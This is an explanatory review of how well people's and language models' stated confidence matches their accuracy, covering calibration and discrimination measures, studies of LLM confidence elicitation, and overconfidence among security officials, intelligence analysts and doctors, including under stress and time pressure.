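# Calibration of confidence under crisis conditions in people and language models

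## What is calibrated confidence, and why is a crisis a hard test of it?

Confidence calibration is the match between how sure someone is and how often they are right. If a weather forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain on a hundred days, and it rains on about sixty of them, her 60% forecasts are well calibrated. The same test works for anyone or anything that attaches a probability to a claim, including a doctor making a diagnosis, an analyst estimating whether an army will invade, or a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

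Psychologists have tested people this way for decades, and they usually find overconfidence, meaning that average confidence exceeds average accuracy. Researchers now test language models with almost the same questions and formulas. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave several sets of questions to eleven models from 2024 and 2025. The models' average confidence was 88%, and they were right 79% of the time.

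People care about calibration because they often have to act on an adviser's judgment before they can check it, especially in an emergency, and must then rely mostly on how confident the adviser is. But most of the evidence on calibration comes from surveys, laboratory tasks and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), where questions are plentiful, the answers are known and a mistake does no harm. Confidence that is well calibrated in those settings may not be well calibrated in a crisis.

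### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a doctor says she is 70% sure of every diagnosis she makes, and 70% of her diagnoses are right. She is perfectly calibrated, but her stated confidence doesn't help a patient decide whether to get a second opinion, because it is the same whether the diagnosis is right or wrong.

Ana lacks discrimination, which means having higher confidence when she is right than when she is wrong. Psychologists also call this resolution or metacognitive sensitivity. A person can discriminate well and still be badly calibrated. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) describe an imaginary quiz-taker who gives 90% confidence to every answer she gets right and 80% to every answer she gets wrong, and who gets 60% right overall. Her average confidence is 86%, which is 26 points too high, but her confidence still identifies all her errors because every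 answer she gives 80% is wrong.

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer came with higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Ana scores 0.5, the same as a coin toss, and the quiz-taker scores 1, the highest possible.

This can happen in real people too. Reyes, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *Self-Knowledge Dim-Out*, measured how much cortisol, a stress hormone, students released during a stressful speaking and arithmetic test. A year later they had 27 of those students judge which of two brief displays contained a patch of higher contrast. Average confidence was 84% and accuracy was 83%, with no significant difference between the high, medium and low cortisol groups, so all three looked well calibrated. But the AUROC was 0.78 in the low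 group, 0.73 in the medium group and 0.68 in the high group. Comparing only average confidence with average accuracy would have missed this difference, though the exact sizes deserve little weight with nine people per group.

### The measures, worked by hand

Give Ana two colleagues, Ben and Carla. Each of the three makes twenty diagnoses and gets fourteen right.

| | Stated confidence | Correct | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
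|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70% on all 20 | 14 of 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Ben | 90% on 10, 50% on 10 | 8 of 10, 6 of 10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| Carla | 90% on all 20 | 14 of 20 | 20 points | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Overconfidence is average confidence minus average accuracy. Carla's is 90 − 70 = 20 points. Ben's average confidence and average accuracy are both 70%, so his overconfidence is zero, but only because two errors cancel out. He is ten points overconfident when he says 90% and ten points underconfident when he says 50%.

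Expected calibration error (ECE) catches this, because it ignores the direction of each mistake. One sorts the answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. For Ben, the formula gives ½ × |0.8 − 0.9| + ½ × |0.6 − 0.5| = 0.10. Real confidence figures are more scattered than Ben's, so researchers have to choose how to group them. Michael and colleagues use ten equal intervals plus a separate group for answers given with exactly 100% confidence.

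The Brier score works one answer at a time. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability f and the outcome c, where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − c)²

Each answer Ben gives at 90% adds 0.01 to his total if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, and each answer at 50% adds 0.25 either way. His total is 8 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 + 10 × 0.25 = 4.20. Dividing by twenty gives a score of 0.21, and lower scores are better. Carla's 0.25 is the score she would have got by saying 50% every time.

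If someone believes a claim has probability p but states q, the expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The speaker can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when q equals p. Squaring the error therefore gives honesty the best expected score, and a formula with this property is called a proper scoring rule. ECE is not a proper scoring rule, because Ana gets a perfect score of zero on it just by knowing her own average.

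Fleming and Lau also describe how the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into parts. The score equals a penalty for poor calibration, plus a penalty for the difficulty of the questions, minus a credit for discrimination. The difficulty penalty is accuracy × (1 − accuracy), which is largest when someone gets half the questions right. It is 0.21 for all three doctors. The calibration penalty is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy within each group, which is 0 for Ana, 0.01 for Ben and 0.04 for Carla. The discrimination credit depends on how far the groups' accuracy spreads around overall accuracy. It is 0.01 for Ben and 0 for the other two, so Ben's credit cancels his calibration penalty and he ties with Ana.

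Most patients should still prefer Ben. A hospital that knew his record could read his 90% as 80% and his 50% as 60%, which would lower his Brier score to 0.20. It could also read Carla's 90% as 70%, which would make her forecasts match Ana's. No similar adjustment would improve Ana's forecasts, because she would have to learn something new about her cases. In general, adjusting a forecaster's stated probabilities can correct calibration but can't improve discrimination. The adjustment requires a record of past cases that resemble the present one.

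Accuracy also affects these measures, which makes it harder to compare people with models. The same person tends to have a higher AUROC on an easy task than on a hard one. Fleming and Lau therefore recommend judging discrimination against the best possible at a given level of performance. Their preferred ratio, meta-d′/d′, equals 1 when confidence draws on all the evidence used for the answer, and 0.7 when 30% of that evidence is lost. Experts and models seldom have the same accuracy on the same questions, so comparing their raw AUROCs can be misleading.

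### Three things called overconfidence

Overconfidence in everyday speech covers at least three different errors. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, pulled them apart.

- **Overestimation** is thinking you did better than you did. A student believes she got five questions right out of ten and actually got three.
- **Overplacement** is thinking you did better *than other people* when you didn't. A student guesses that her score was the best in the class, and half the class beat her.
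- **Overprecision** is being too certain that your beliefs are accurate. Researchers ask for the length of the Nile, say, and for a range that the respondent is 90% sure contains the answer. Such ranges contain it less than half the time.

These errors don't rise and fall together. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own scores while wrongly believing they did worse than others, and on easy tasks both errors reverse. Overprecision is more persistent, and Moore and Healy concede that their theory does little to explain when it appears.

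To measure overestimation, overplacement and overprecision together, they had 82 students take eighteen short quizzes and assign a probability to every possible score from 0 to 10, both for themselves and for another randomly chosen participant. A proper scoring rule set the payments for these predictions, from nothing for being certain and wrong to $2 for being certain and right. Overestimation is the average score a student's probabilities predict for her, minus her actual score. Overplacement is the amount by which her predicted lead over the other participant exceeds her actual lead. Overprecision is a probability distribution that is too narrow.

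Most studies use a much simpler method, in which researchers ask a question such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and then ask how likely the answer is to be right. Moore and Healy point out that this combines two of the errors, since being too sure of "liqueur" means overrating both one's performance and the precision of one's knowledge. The overconfidence figure, ECE and the calibration part of the Brier score therefore also combine these errors when they are calculated from such questions. AUROC measures none of the three errors, and no measure based only on one person's answers can detect overplacement.

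Michael and colleagues took their overconfidence formula for language models from this psychological tradition, so the nine-point gap they found is also a mixture. That matters little when comparing models with people who answered the same kind of question. But the gap doesn't show that a model will give too narrow a range for the deaths in an epidemic, or that a health minister will overrate the country's readiness compared with its neighbours'.

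### How to read a model's confidence

A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. It learns these probabilities in pre-training, by predicting the next token across an enormous body of text. In post-training, developers then train the model on people's preferences between answers and on rewards for correct ones, which turns the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. Post-training can change how confident the model sounds as well as what it answers.

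*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 methods for estimating a language model's confidence in medical consultations. Four rely on what the model states, ten on token probabilities, and thirteen on agreement among repeated answers.

**Stated confidence** is the confidence a model reports when asked. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows the model its own answer and asks for a number from 0, "completely unsure", to 100, "absolutely certain". *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten phrases instead, from "No chance" for 0–10% to "Almost certain" for 90–100%. Stated confidence is the closest thing to what a human expert gives, and the only kind an ordinary user will see. It can also be worthless. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models of 3 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable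 numbers inside a model) give a near-maximum figure more than 90% of the time when they are just asked for a percentage, whether they are right or wrong.

**Token probability** measures confidence using the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer, rather than the confidence it states. These are usually averaged so that long answers aren't penalized for their length. A variant called P(True) prompts the model to judge whether a proposed answer is true or false and uses the probability it gives to "true". The basic version measures how likely a particular string of words is in a particular context, not how likely the claim is to be correct. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept five models' answers fixed and changed only the text before them. The average token score was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced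 the answer. Judged by ECE, the change reversed whether stated confidence or token probability was better calibrated in 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. A published claim that one is better calibrated than the other may therefore depend heavily on the choice of prompt.

**Agreement** is measured by asking a model the same question many times, with some randomness in its answers, and counting how often the most common answer comes up. Because every answer comes from the same model, it can make the same mistake every time. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed fifty answers per question from GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, on a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. At least 80% of the answers agreed in 77% of cases, and in those cases the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Agreement also isn't strictly a probability,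 since with four options even random guessing produces agreement of about a quarter.

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, compared stated confidence with agreement across repeated answers, using the same hundred trivia questions for two families of models. Stated confidence did surprisingly well, with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94, against 0.77 and 0.79 for agreement with three further answers. However, these figures rest on only nine and eight errors respectively. In six of those seventeen errors, all three further answers agreed with the wrong one. Rewording the request for confidence, with the answer held fixed, moved the stated figure by 4 to 8 points on average, enough to change 4% to 9% of decisions for someone who acts only above 80%. Large models evidently do much better than small ones on trivia, but trivia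 questions are very different from those that arise in a crisis.

### What a crisis adds

Boin and 't Hart (2007), in *The Crisis Approach*, use a standard definition of a crisis, in which policymakers face a serious threat to the basic structures or values of a system and have to make vital decisions under time pressure and great uncertainty. Hermann (1969), in *International Crisis as a Situational Variable*, had already argued that a crisis combines three separate dimensions: a threat to important goals, little time to respond, and surprise. Each can be present without the others. The Cuban missile crisis had all three. The Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948 brought high threat and little time, but American officials had seen it coming, and their general in Germany had proposed an airlift more than two months before. Britain's sudden notice in 1947 that it would stop supporting Greece was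 threatening and surprising, but it left Washington weeks to think. These differences seem to matter in practice. Hermann and Dayton (2014), in *Transboundary Crises through the Eyes of Policymakers*, found across 81 cases that the urgency and surprise policymakers perceived helped shape how they made decisions.

For testing confidence, four parts are worth separating.

*Unfamiliarity* means that the person or model making the judgment has seen nothing much like the case before. For a model, this is a gap between the cases in its training and the case in front of it, which researchers call distribution shift. *Rarity* means that such events seldom happen to anyone. The two overlap, but an event can be rare without being unfamiliar, or the reverse. Engine failure at take-off is rare, but pilots regularly rehearse it in simulators. A new virus can infect millions within months and still baffle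 the doctors treating it. Rarity also makes calibration harder to measure, because measuring it takes many judgments and rare events supply few. *Pressure* covers deadlines and stress, which people feel in the body but a model can encounter only as words in a prompt or as a limit on how much reasoning it may write. *Costly error* means that a mistake does great or irreversible harm.

Pressure may not be the worst of these. Kahneman and Klein came from rival schools, one sceptical of expert intuition and one impressed by it, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to predict and the expert has had a chance to learn its regularities. Fire commanders decide in moments, often considering a single option, and they do well because they draw on more than a decade of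 fires. Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, using field tests and interviews, under no emergency pressure. He felt sure he could tell who would succeed, and he still felt sure after statistics showed that the assessments were nearly worthless. The fire research examined decisions without scoring anyone's stated probabilities, so it doesn't show that the commanders were well calibrated. But the contrast suggests that losing the chance to learn is more dangerous than losing time, and rare, unfamiliar events take away that chance.

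Each part of a crisis can harm accuracy, calibration and the decision itself. For example, an engineer's judgments about damaged dams might normally be right nine times in ten, but only six times in ten when she faces a kind of crack she has never seen. Her accuracy has fallen either way, but she stays calibrated if she lowers her stated confidence from 90% to 60%, and becomes overconfident if she leaves it at 90%.

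The decision can go wrong even when her probabilities are good. Suppose she gives a well-calibrated 20% chance of a collapse. The mayor hears that the dam will probably hold and leaves everyone at home. If failing to evacuate before a collapse is nine times as harmful as evacuating unnecessarily, that is a bad decision, because the town should evacuate whenever the chance of collapse exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. In general, people should act when the probability exceeds the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a miss. Higher stakes should change this threshold but not the probability, unless they carry information about the dam.

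An engineer who reports her 20% estimate as 60% because lives are at risk will get the town evacuated, which is the right outcome, but she will have damaged her calibration. An observer who saw only whether people left couldn't tell her from an engineer who honestly reported 20% to a mayor who understood that 20% was high enough to justify evacuating.

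## How overconfident are experts in high-stakes fields?

An engineer's 20% estimate helps a mayor only if the engineer's estimates are well calibrated. Few high-stakes professions keep the records needed to check this, so researchers have given experts quizzes or reviewed old intelligence reports and hospital notes. In the quizzes, experts are usually overconfident, sometimes extremely so. Results from the old reports are more mixed, and the largest set shows underconfidence.

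### National security officials

In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partner countries studying at military colleges in North America and Europe. About three-quarters were serving officers, and the rest were civilians from places like foreign ministries and intelligence agencies. In most classes more than 90% of the students took part, which limits self-selection bias.

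Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, such as "NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined." Together they made 63,130 judgments. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time (58% in the article's introduction), and statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. When they answered 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

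The officials' careers seem to have done little to improve their calibration. Friedman compares them with 775 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. These people took the same survey as one class of officials. He also compares the officials with volunteers from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in a US government forecasting tournament.

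| Stated probability | True, security officials | True, online workers | True, Good Judgment volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 55% | 75% |
| 95% | 62% | 55% | 85% |

The officials' average Brier score was 0.280 (lower is better). Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.250, and 68% of the officials did worse than that. They had some knowledge, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often. But a 90% answer that is right 57% of the time scores an average of 0.57 × 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.81, or about 0.35. Answering 57% would have scored 0.245, only slightly better than answering 50%, so overconfidence worsened the score on those statements far more than knowledge could have improved it. Friedman calculates that 96% of the officials would have scored better by being less certain of every answer.

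The officials also tended to believe the statements they were given. Answers of 90% and 10% express the same certainty, but the first missed by 33 points and the second by 22. The way the questions happened to be worded could have caused this, so Friedman ran an experiment. He asked some officials how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to 100%. Across 280 questions they added up to 110%, and the total was above 100% for 244 of them. Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a claim could be true than how it could be false, or that they tend to agree with what they are told. A minister who asks how likely an attack is may therefore get a more alarming answer than one who asks how likely it is that there will be no attack.

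The officials answered survey questions from memory, with nothing at stake and less effort than they would put into real decisions. Friedman accepts that he measured intuition, which is only one input to policy. He argues that it still matters because first impressions anchor later analysis and officials who are short of time have little else to go on. That is plausible, but a survey can't show how much of the bias would remain after a week of research and debate. Friedman did rule out some simpler explanations. Officials who used phrases instead of percentages were also overconfident, and the statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time. On about 2,500 forecasts of future events, the officials were even more overconfident than on questions of fact, though the forecasts may also have been harder.

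### The two-minute lesson

Friedman also tested whether a short explanation could reduce overconfidence. Before the survey, 689 officials chosen at random read about how earlier classes had done. The explanation included a graph of those classes' overconfidence and said that nearly all of them would have scored better if they had been less certain. It took two minutes to read on average. Another 643 officials answered the questions without reading it.

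The officials who read the explanation had an average Brier score of 0.274, against 0.291 for the others, but they still did worse than someone who always answered 50%. Their answers were on average 23 points away from 50%, compared with 28 points in the other group, and Friedman attributes 91% of the improvement to this added caution. The explanation contained no information about NATO or ISIS, so it makes sense that it worked mainly by lowering their confidence. They took the survey only once, directly after reading, so nobody knows whether the effect would last until the next emergency. Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* reports that the colleges liked the training enough to build it into their courses, and that Friedman has found similar overconfidence in students and financial professionals.

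The bigger catch is that this lesson assumes the people hearing it are overconfident.

### Forecasts in real intelligence reports

Canada's strategic intelligence analysts were not overconfident. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that fifteen analysts covering the Middle East and Africa had written for the Canadian government between 2005 and 2011. The internal versions of the analysts' reports gave each forecast a numerical probability. One forecast gave a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to start an offensive war in the next six months.

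The analysts' forecasts were on the correct side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their AUROC was 0.94. Their Brier score of 0.074 is the sum of 0.240 for difficulty and 0.016 for miscalibration, minus 0.182 for discrimination. The little miscalibration they showed came mostly from underconfidence, and on average their confidence was about 8 points too low.

Mandel and Barnes could largely repair this afterwards by pushing each probability f towards 0 or 1:

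t = fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ), with a = 2.2

The formula turns 75% into 92%, and it cut the typical gap between forecast and outcome from 12.7 points to 4.2. It would make Friedman's officials even more overconfident, raising a 90% that should have been 57% to 99%. Friedman's lesson, to be less confident, would likewise harm the Canadian analysts, who were already underconfident. Mandel and Barnes warn other agencies not to use the formula without first studying their own forecasts.

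Differences in their tasks may explain why the two groups of security professionals erred in opposite directions. The analysts had time to do research, usually consulted other experts, and had every forecast reviewed by their managers. They also wrote their own forecasts, so they could leave out questions they had no idea about, while Friedman's officials had to answer whatever he asked. Some of the analysts' forecasts were probably easy, since most countries that aren't at war don't start one in the next six months.

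Mandel and Barnes put more weight on professional caution. Analysts answer personally to sceptical managers and policymakers, and a confident mistake on an important question can have serious consequences for them. If this makes analysts cautious, they should be more underconfident on harder and more important forecasts, and they were. Their median underconfidence was 11 points on harder forecasts and 4 on easier ones, and 7 points on more important forecasts and 4 on less important ones. They also made few forecasts between 40% and 60%, so they weren't simply avoiding commitment. Still, nobody randomly assigned analysts to have their forecasts reviewed or not, so the evidence can't separate caution from review or from the choice of what to forecast.

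The scoring excluded about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because they were worded too vaguely to judge whether they came true. Counting these as partly right or unknown raises the Brier score only to 0.090. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed roughly a decade of this Canadian work and again found that the forecasts were accurate but underconfident, whether or not the analysts gave numbers.

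American reports have fared worse. Researchers took 99 forecasts from 41 highly regarded intelligence reports published between 2012 and 2014, and asked experienced analysts to read the reports and estimate the probability each forecast implied. Events with an implied probability of around 70% happened in 8 cases out of 24, which is badly overconfident. Events at around 30% happened in 1 case out of 29, which is underconfident. But on 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, the readers' estimates differed by 50 points or more. Mandel and Irwin found that Canadian forecasts also lose a lot of accuracy when readers rely on their own interpretation of words like "likely". Readers' interpretations may therefore explain some of the apparent miscalibration. They can't explain all of it, because a prediction market inside the American agencies, where staff gave explicit probabilities by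 betting on the same questions, also overestimated the chance that events would happen. Events the market put at around 70% happened in 4 cases out of 15.

The Good Judgment Project's volunteers fall between the Canadian analysts and Friedman's officials. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) analysed almost half a million forecasts made by 2,860 volunteers over three years. On average the volunteers were 65.4% confident and 63.3% accurate, although the organisers had picked difficult questions. The volunteers' ratings of their own expertise on a question had little relation to how well they did on it.

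Moore and colleagues randomly assigned the volunteers to work alone or in online teams, and to get an hour of probability training or none. People who worked alone without training were overconfident by 4.3 points, and trained teams by 0.7. Teams mostly improved accuracy, while training mostly lowered confidence. Neither treatment can explain most of the gap between these volunteers and Friedman's officials, since the volunteers' overconfidence was small even without them. The conditions that all the volunteers shared are more likely explanations. They could look things up, skip questions and revise their forecasts as often as they liked, and they knew they would be scored. The website also made them divide 100% among all the possible outcomes, which should prevent the excess seen in Friedman's paired answers, which added up to 110%.

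The volunteer forecasters did worst on the forecasts they were surest of. When they were completely certain, they were right only 84% of the time. Their near-certain forecasts did especially badly when made soon after a question opened. In a crisis, people often have to make forecasts at that stage, before much information has come in.

### Doctors

Doctors face conditions closer to an emergency than most analysts do, but the cleanest experiments on their confidence still use written cases. In one, 118 American general internists (doctors who treat adults) diagnosed two easier cases and two harder ones online, receiving the patient's history, examination and test results in stages. They got 55% of the easier cases right and 6% of the harder ones, yet their average confidence only fell from 7.2 out of 10 on the easier cases to 6.4 on the harder ones. A rating of 6.4 isn't quite the same as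 a stated probability of 64%, but it is still far too high for an accuracy of 6%.

Newer experiments had similar results. In *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students* (2025), average confidence stayed between 6.1 and 7.2 out of 10 across seven cases, while the share of correct answers ranged from 35% to 70%. *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology* (2023) found that doctors working outside their main specialty were highly confident whether their diagnoses were right or wrong.

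Doctors may notice that a case is difficult without lowering their confidence enough to match. The internists asked for more reference material on the harder cases. In *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience* (2025), a study of facial skin lesions, accuracy roughly followed how difficult doctors said the case was but didn't seem to follow their confidence. If that holds up, asking doctors how hard a case is may be more useful than asking how sure they are.

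Confidence also affects patient care, as internists asked for fewer extra tests the more confident they were. In a review of experimental studies, *Confidence and certainty in medical diagnoses within acute healthcare*, Aiyer, Higham and Yeung (2025) call overconfidence an important source of medical error.

Autopsies can show how often doctors' diagnoses of real patients were right. *Should we confirm our clinical diagnostic certainty by autopsies?* (Podbregar, Voga and Krivec, 2001) compared diagnoses with autopsy results for 126 people who had died in one hospital's intensive care unit. According to the conference abstract of the same study, *Diagnostic accuracy in the medical intensive care unit* (2001), autopsies fully confirmed 60% of the diagnoses held with complete certainty, 40% of those held with minor uncertainty and 34% of those held with major uncertainty. Doctors seemed somewhat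 more accurate when they were more certain, but with so few patients the differences weren't statistically significant. The most serious mistakes were almost as common when doctors were certain, with autopsies uncovering a fatal condition that might have been treated in 8.7% of the "certain" cases and 10.5% of the most uncertain ones.

The 60% sounds worse than it is, because a diagnosis didn't count as fully correct if the autopsy found any other active disease, even one that wouldn't have changed the treatment. It also covers only patients who died, and fewer than half of those. Doctors presumably do better with patients who live.

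Intensive care staff can also be too pessimistic. In *Subjective and objective survival prediction in mechanically ventilated critically ill patients* (2023), doctors and nurses estimated the chance that patients on ventilators would be alive after 28 days. They distinguished survivors from non-survivors fairly well, with AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.78. But when they estimated a survival chance between 0% and 60%, actual survival was about 20 percentage points higher. This bias makes them overconfident at the low end of that range and underconfident at the high end. A doctor who gives a patient no chance of surviving is wrong about one time in five, while a doctor who says 60% is underrating a patient whose real chance is about 80%. The first mistake is more dangerous when a family is deciding whether to continue treatment.

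In trauma care, doctors' doubts seem to be informative. *Diagnostic accuracy of clinical examination to identify life- and limb-threatening injuries* (2023) examined doctors' notes for words such as "possibly". When doctors hedged, they missed fewer serious injuries but raised more false alarms, so an unhedged diagnosis of a serious injury was more likely to be right. There is little evidence from emergencies outside hospitals. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* (2025) covers only three studies of overconfidence. In one, staff were wrong about survival or recovery after cardiac arrest in a third of their assessments, but this can't show overconfidence unless we know how sure they were.

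### Hard questions and noisy confidence

The internists' results are an extreme case of the hard-easy effect, which Lichtenstein and Fischhoff described in 1977. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and less overconfident, or even underconfident, on easy ones. Language models show a similar pattern. One explanation is that people don't adjust their confidence enough when questions get harder. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu argued in 1994 that random error in people's confidence can also make them look overconfident or underconfident, even if they have no bias.

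Someone whose errors in estimating probabilities are as often low as high can still look overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Suppose she answers questions with two options, A and B, and her estimate of the probability of A is equally often 10 points too low, exactly right or 10 points too high. On very hard questions the true probability is 50%, so she estimates 40%, 50% or 60%. When her estimate is 40%, she picks B and says she is 60% sure. She therefore reports 60%, 50% and 60%, an average of 57%, but is right half the time, so she looks 7 points overconfident. On very easy questions A is certainly correct, and her estimates are 90%, 100% and 110%, the last of which she has to report as 100%. Her average is 97% and she is always right, so she looks 3 points underconfident.

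Noise also distorts calibration graphs. Suppose a forecaster faces many events that each have a 70% chance of happening, and her forecasts vary randomly between 50% and 90%. Her average forecast is exactly right, but only 70% of the events she gave a 90% chance will happen.

Noise like this can explain only part of the evidence. It probably flattens the graph for Friedman's officials, since any unreliability in their answers would make their 90% statements true less often. It can't explain why their paired answers added up to 110%, because errors that are as often high as low would leave the total at 100%. It explains the Canadian forecasts even less well. Noise near the ends of the scale could make analysts look underconfident, but mainly on easy forecasts, and the Canadian analysts were more underconfident on hard ones.

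Testing experts only on hard cases can also make them look overconfident. Suppose a set of symptoms means a common disease in 64% of patients and something rarer in the rest. A perfectly calibrated doctor will be 64% confident in the common disease every time. If researchers test her only on a patient with the rarer disease, she will look very overconfident. This may account for some of the internists' 6%. Doctors can be well calibrated in general and still misdiagnose an unusual case. A crisis may be such a case, looking like something familiar and turning out to be something else.

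Noise likewise changes the explanation for the expert's miscalibration, but someone who has to act on a claim made with 90% confidence still needs to know that such claims come true 57% of the time.

### Why weather forecasters do better

Weather forecasters are the standard example of well-calibrated experts. Moore and colleagues cite 1977 work by Murphy and Winkler in which meteorologists forecasting the next day's rain had an average Brier score of 0.13. The Good Judgment volunteers reached 0.14 only in the last week before each question closed. Skilled bridge players, who judge whether they will make a contract and find out a few minutes later, are also very well calibrated, according to Mandel and Barnes.

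Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for trusting intuition, a regular environment and a chance to learn it, fit both groups. A meteorologist who forecasts a 30% chance of rain learns the next day whether it rained, and she repeats this in similar weather hundreds of times a year. Her forecast doesn't affect the rain, and the outcome is hard to dispute.

Security officials get almost no feedback on their probability judgments. Every class Friedman surveyed told him that such feedback was new to them. Doctors get some, but it is slow and patchy. They seldom have reason to doubt a diagnosis if the patient recovers, and many patients who die never have an autopsy. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for spotting which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling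 patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was infecting them with the disease he predicted.

Lack of feedback is a good but incomplete explanation for overconfidence. The Canadian analysts did well without any systematic scoring of their forecasts. The Good Judgment volunteers got regular scores, and their calibration improved during each year, but people with three years' experience were about as well calibrated as people with one. An hour of training seems to have improved their calibration more than the extra years did.

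US intelligence agencies became better at judging which countries wanted nuclear weapons, an encouraging example of professionals improving at real work. Miller (2022), in the online appendix to *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, scored 199 of these judgments from National Intelligence Estimates, the agencies' formal joint assessments. Judgments stated as certain were right 6 times out of 14 in 1957 and 1958, and 29 times out of 31 from 1960 to 1966.

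Miller credits learning from early failures, and he tests several other explanations. The improvement came before President Kennedy made proliferation a priority. The board in charge of the estimates had as many of its original members in 1960 as in 1958, and the new spy satellites were mostly pointed at countries other than those where the forecasts improved. The analysts' language also did not become vaguer.

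The numbers are small, and they contain less independent evidence than they suggest because the estimates repeatedly covered the same countries. West Germany and Japan account for 40 of the 199 judgments, so one corrected belief about Japan could produce several correct forecasts. The timing also fits poorly with an explanation based on feedback, because the forecasts looked ten years ahead by default and most of the predictions from 1957 still had years to run in 1960. If the analysts did learn from their mistakes, they must have noticed many of them long before the forecasts came due.

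## Do stress and time pressure make people's confidence less reliable?

The American analysts who got better at judging nuclear programmes had years to notice their mistakes. In an emergency, people may have only minutes, and they may also be frightened or exhausted. This pressure could make them less accurate, raise or lower their average confidence, or weaken their discrimination, which is how well their confidence separates their correct judgements from their mistakes. Any of these effects can happen without the others.

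In experiments, stress and deadlines have barely changed people's average confidence. Stress may make confidence less useful for telling correct answers from incorrect ones, but the studies are small and their results partly conflict. Having money at stake affects average confidence more clearly, and often makes overconfidence worse.

### Stress hormones

Reyes and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.68 for strong cortisol responders and 0.78 for weak ones, a bigger gap than it sounds. Suppose someone makes 100 judgments, 17 of them wrong, and can recheck the 20 she is least sure of. If her confidence follows one bell curve for right answers and another for wrong ones, she will catch eight or nine of the errors with an AUROC of 0.78 and about six with 0.68. Rechecking 20 at random would catch three or four.

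It's less clear that stress caused the difference. Reyes and colleagues compared different people rather than testing the same people both calm and stressed. The students had taken the stressful speaking test a year earlier, and the only deliberate stressor during the confidence task was an experimenter who walked in halfway through and said there was a problem with their responses. The researchers think the strong responders found the laboratory stressful, and these students' heart rates varied more during the first half of the task. But reported anxiety rose by similar amounts in all groups, so some lasting difference between the students could explain both the strong cortisol responses and the poor discrimination.

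In *Hydrocortisone decreases metacognitive efficiency independent of perceived stress*, Reyes, Vivanco-Carlevari and colleagues (2020) gave 22 men a pill containing 20 mg of hydrocortisone, a synthetic form of cortisol, and gave 24 men a placebo. Earlier research suggests that this dose raises cortisol about as much as military training does. The men then made 300 judgments about contrast, in five blocks. In the first three blocks, the hydrocortisone group had a lower meta-d′/d′, a ratio that compares how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with the best possible at a given accuracy. In the last two blocks, the groups didn't differ. The hydrocortisone group felt no more stressed than the placebo group, so the hormone seems able to make confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones without any anxious thoughts.

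This is the best evidence that stress hormones can make confidence less reliable, but two results complicate it. Cortisol was still high in the last two blocks, when the effect had gone. The hydrocortisone group was also better at the contrast task itself in the second block, and a higher d′ by itself lowers the ratio. The researchers adjusted for this, and the effect also appeared in two other blocks.

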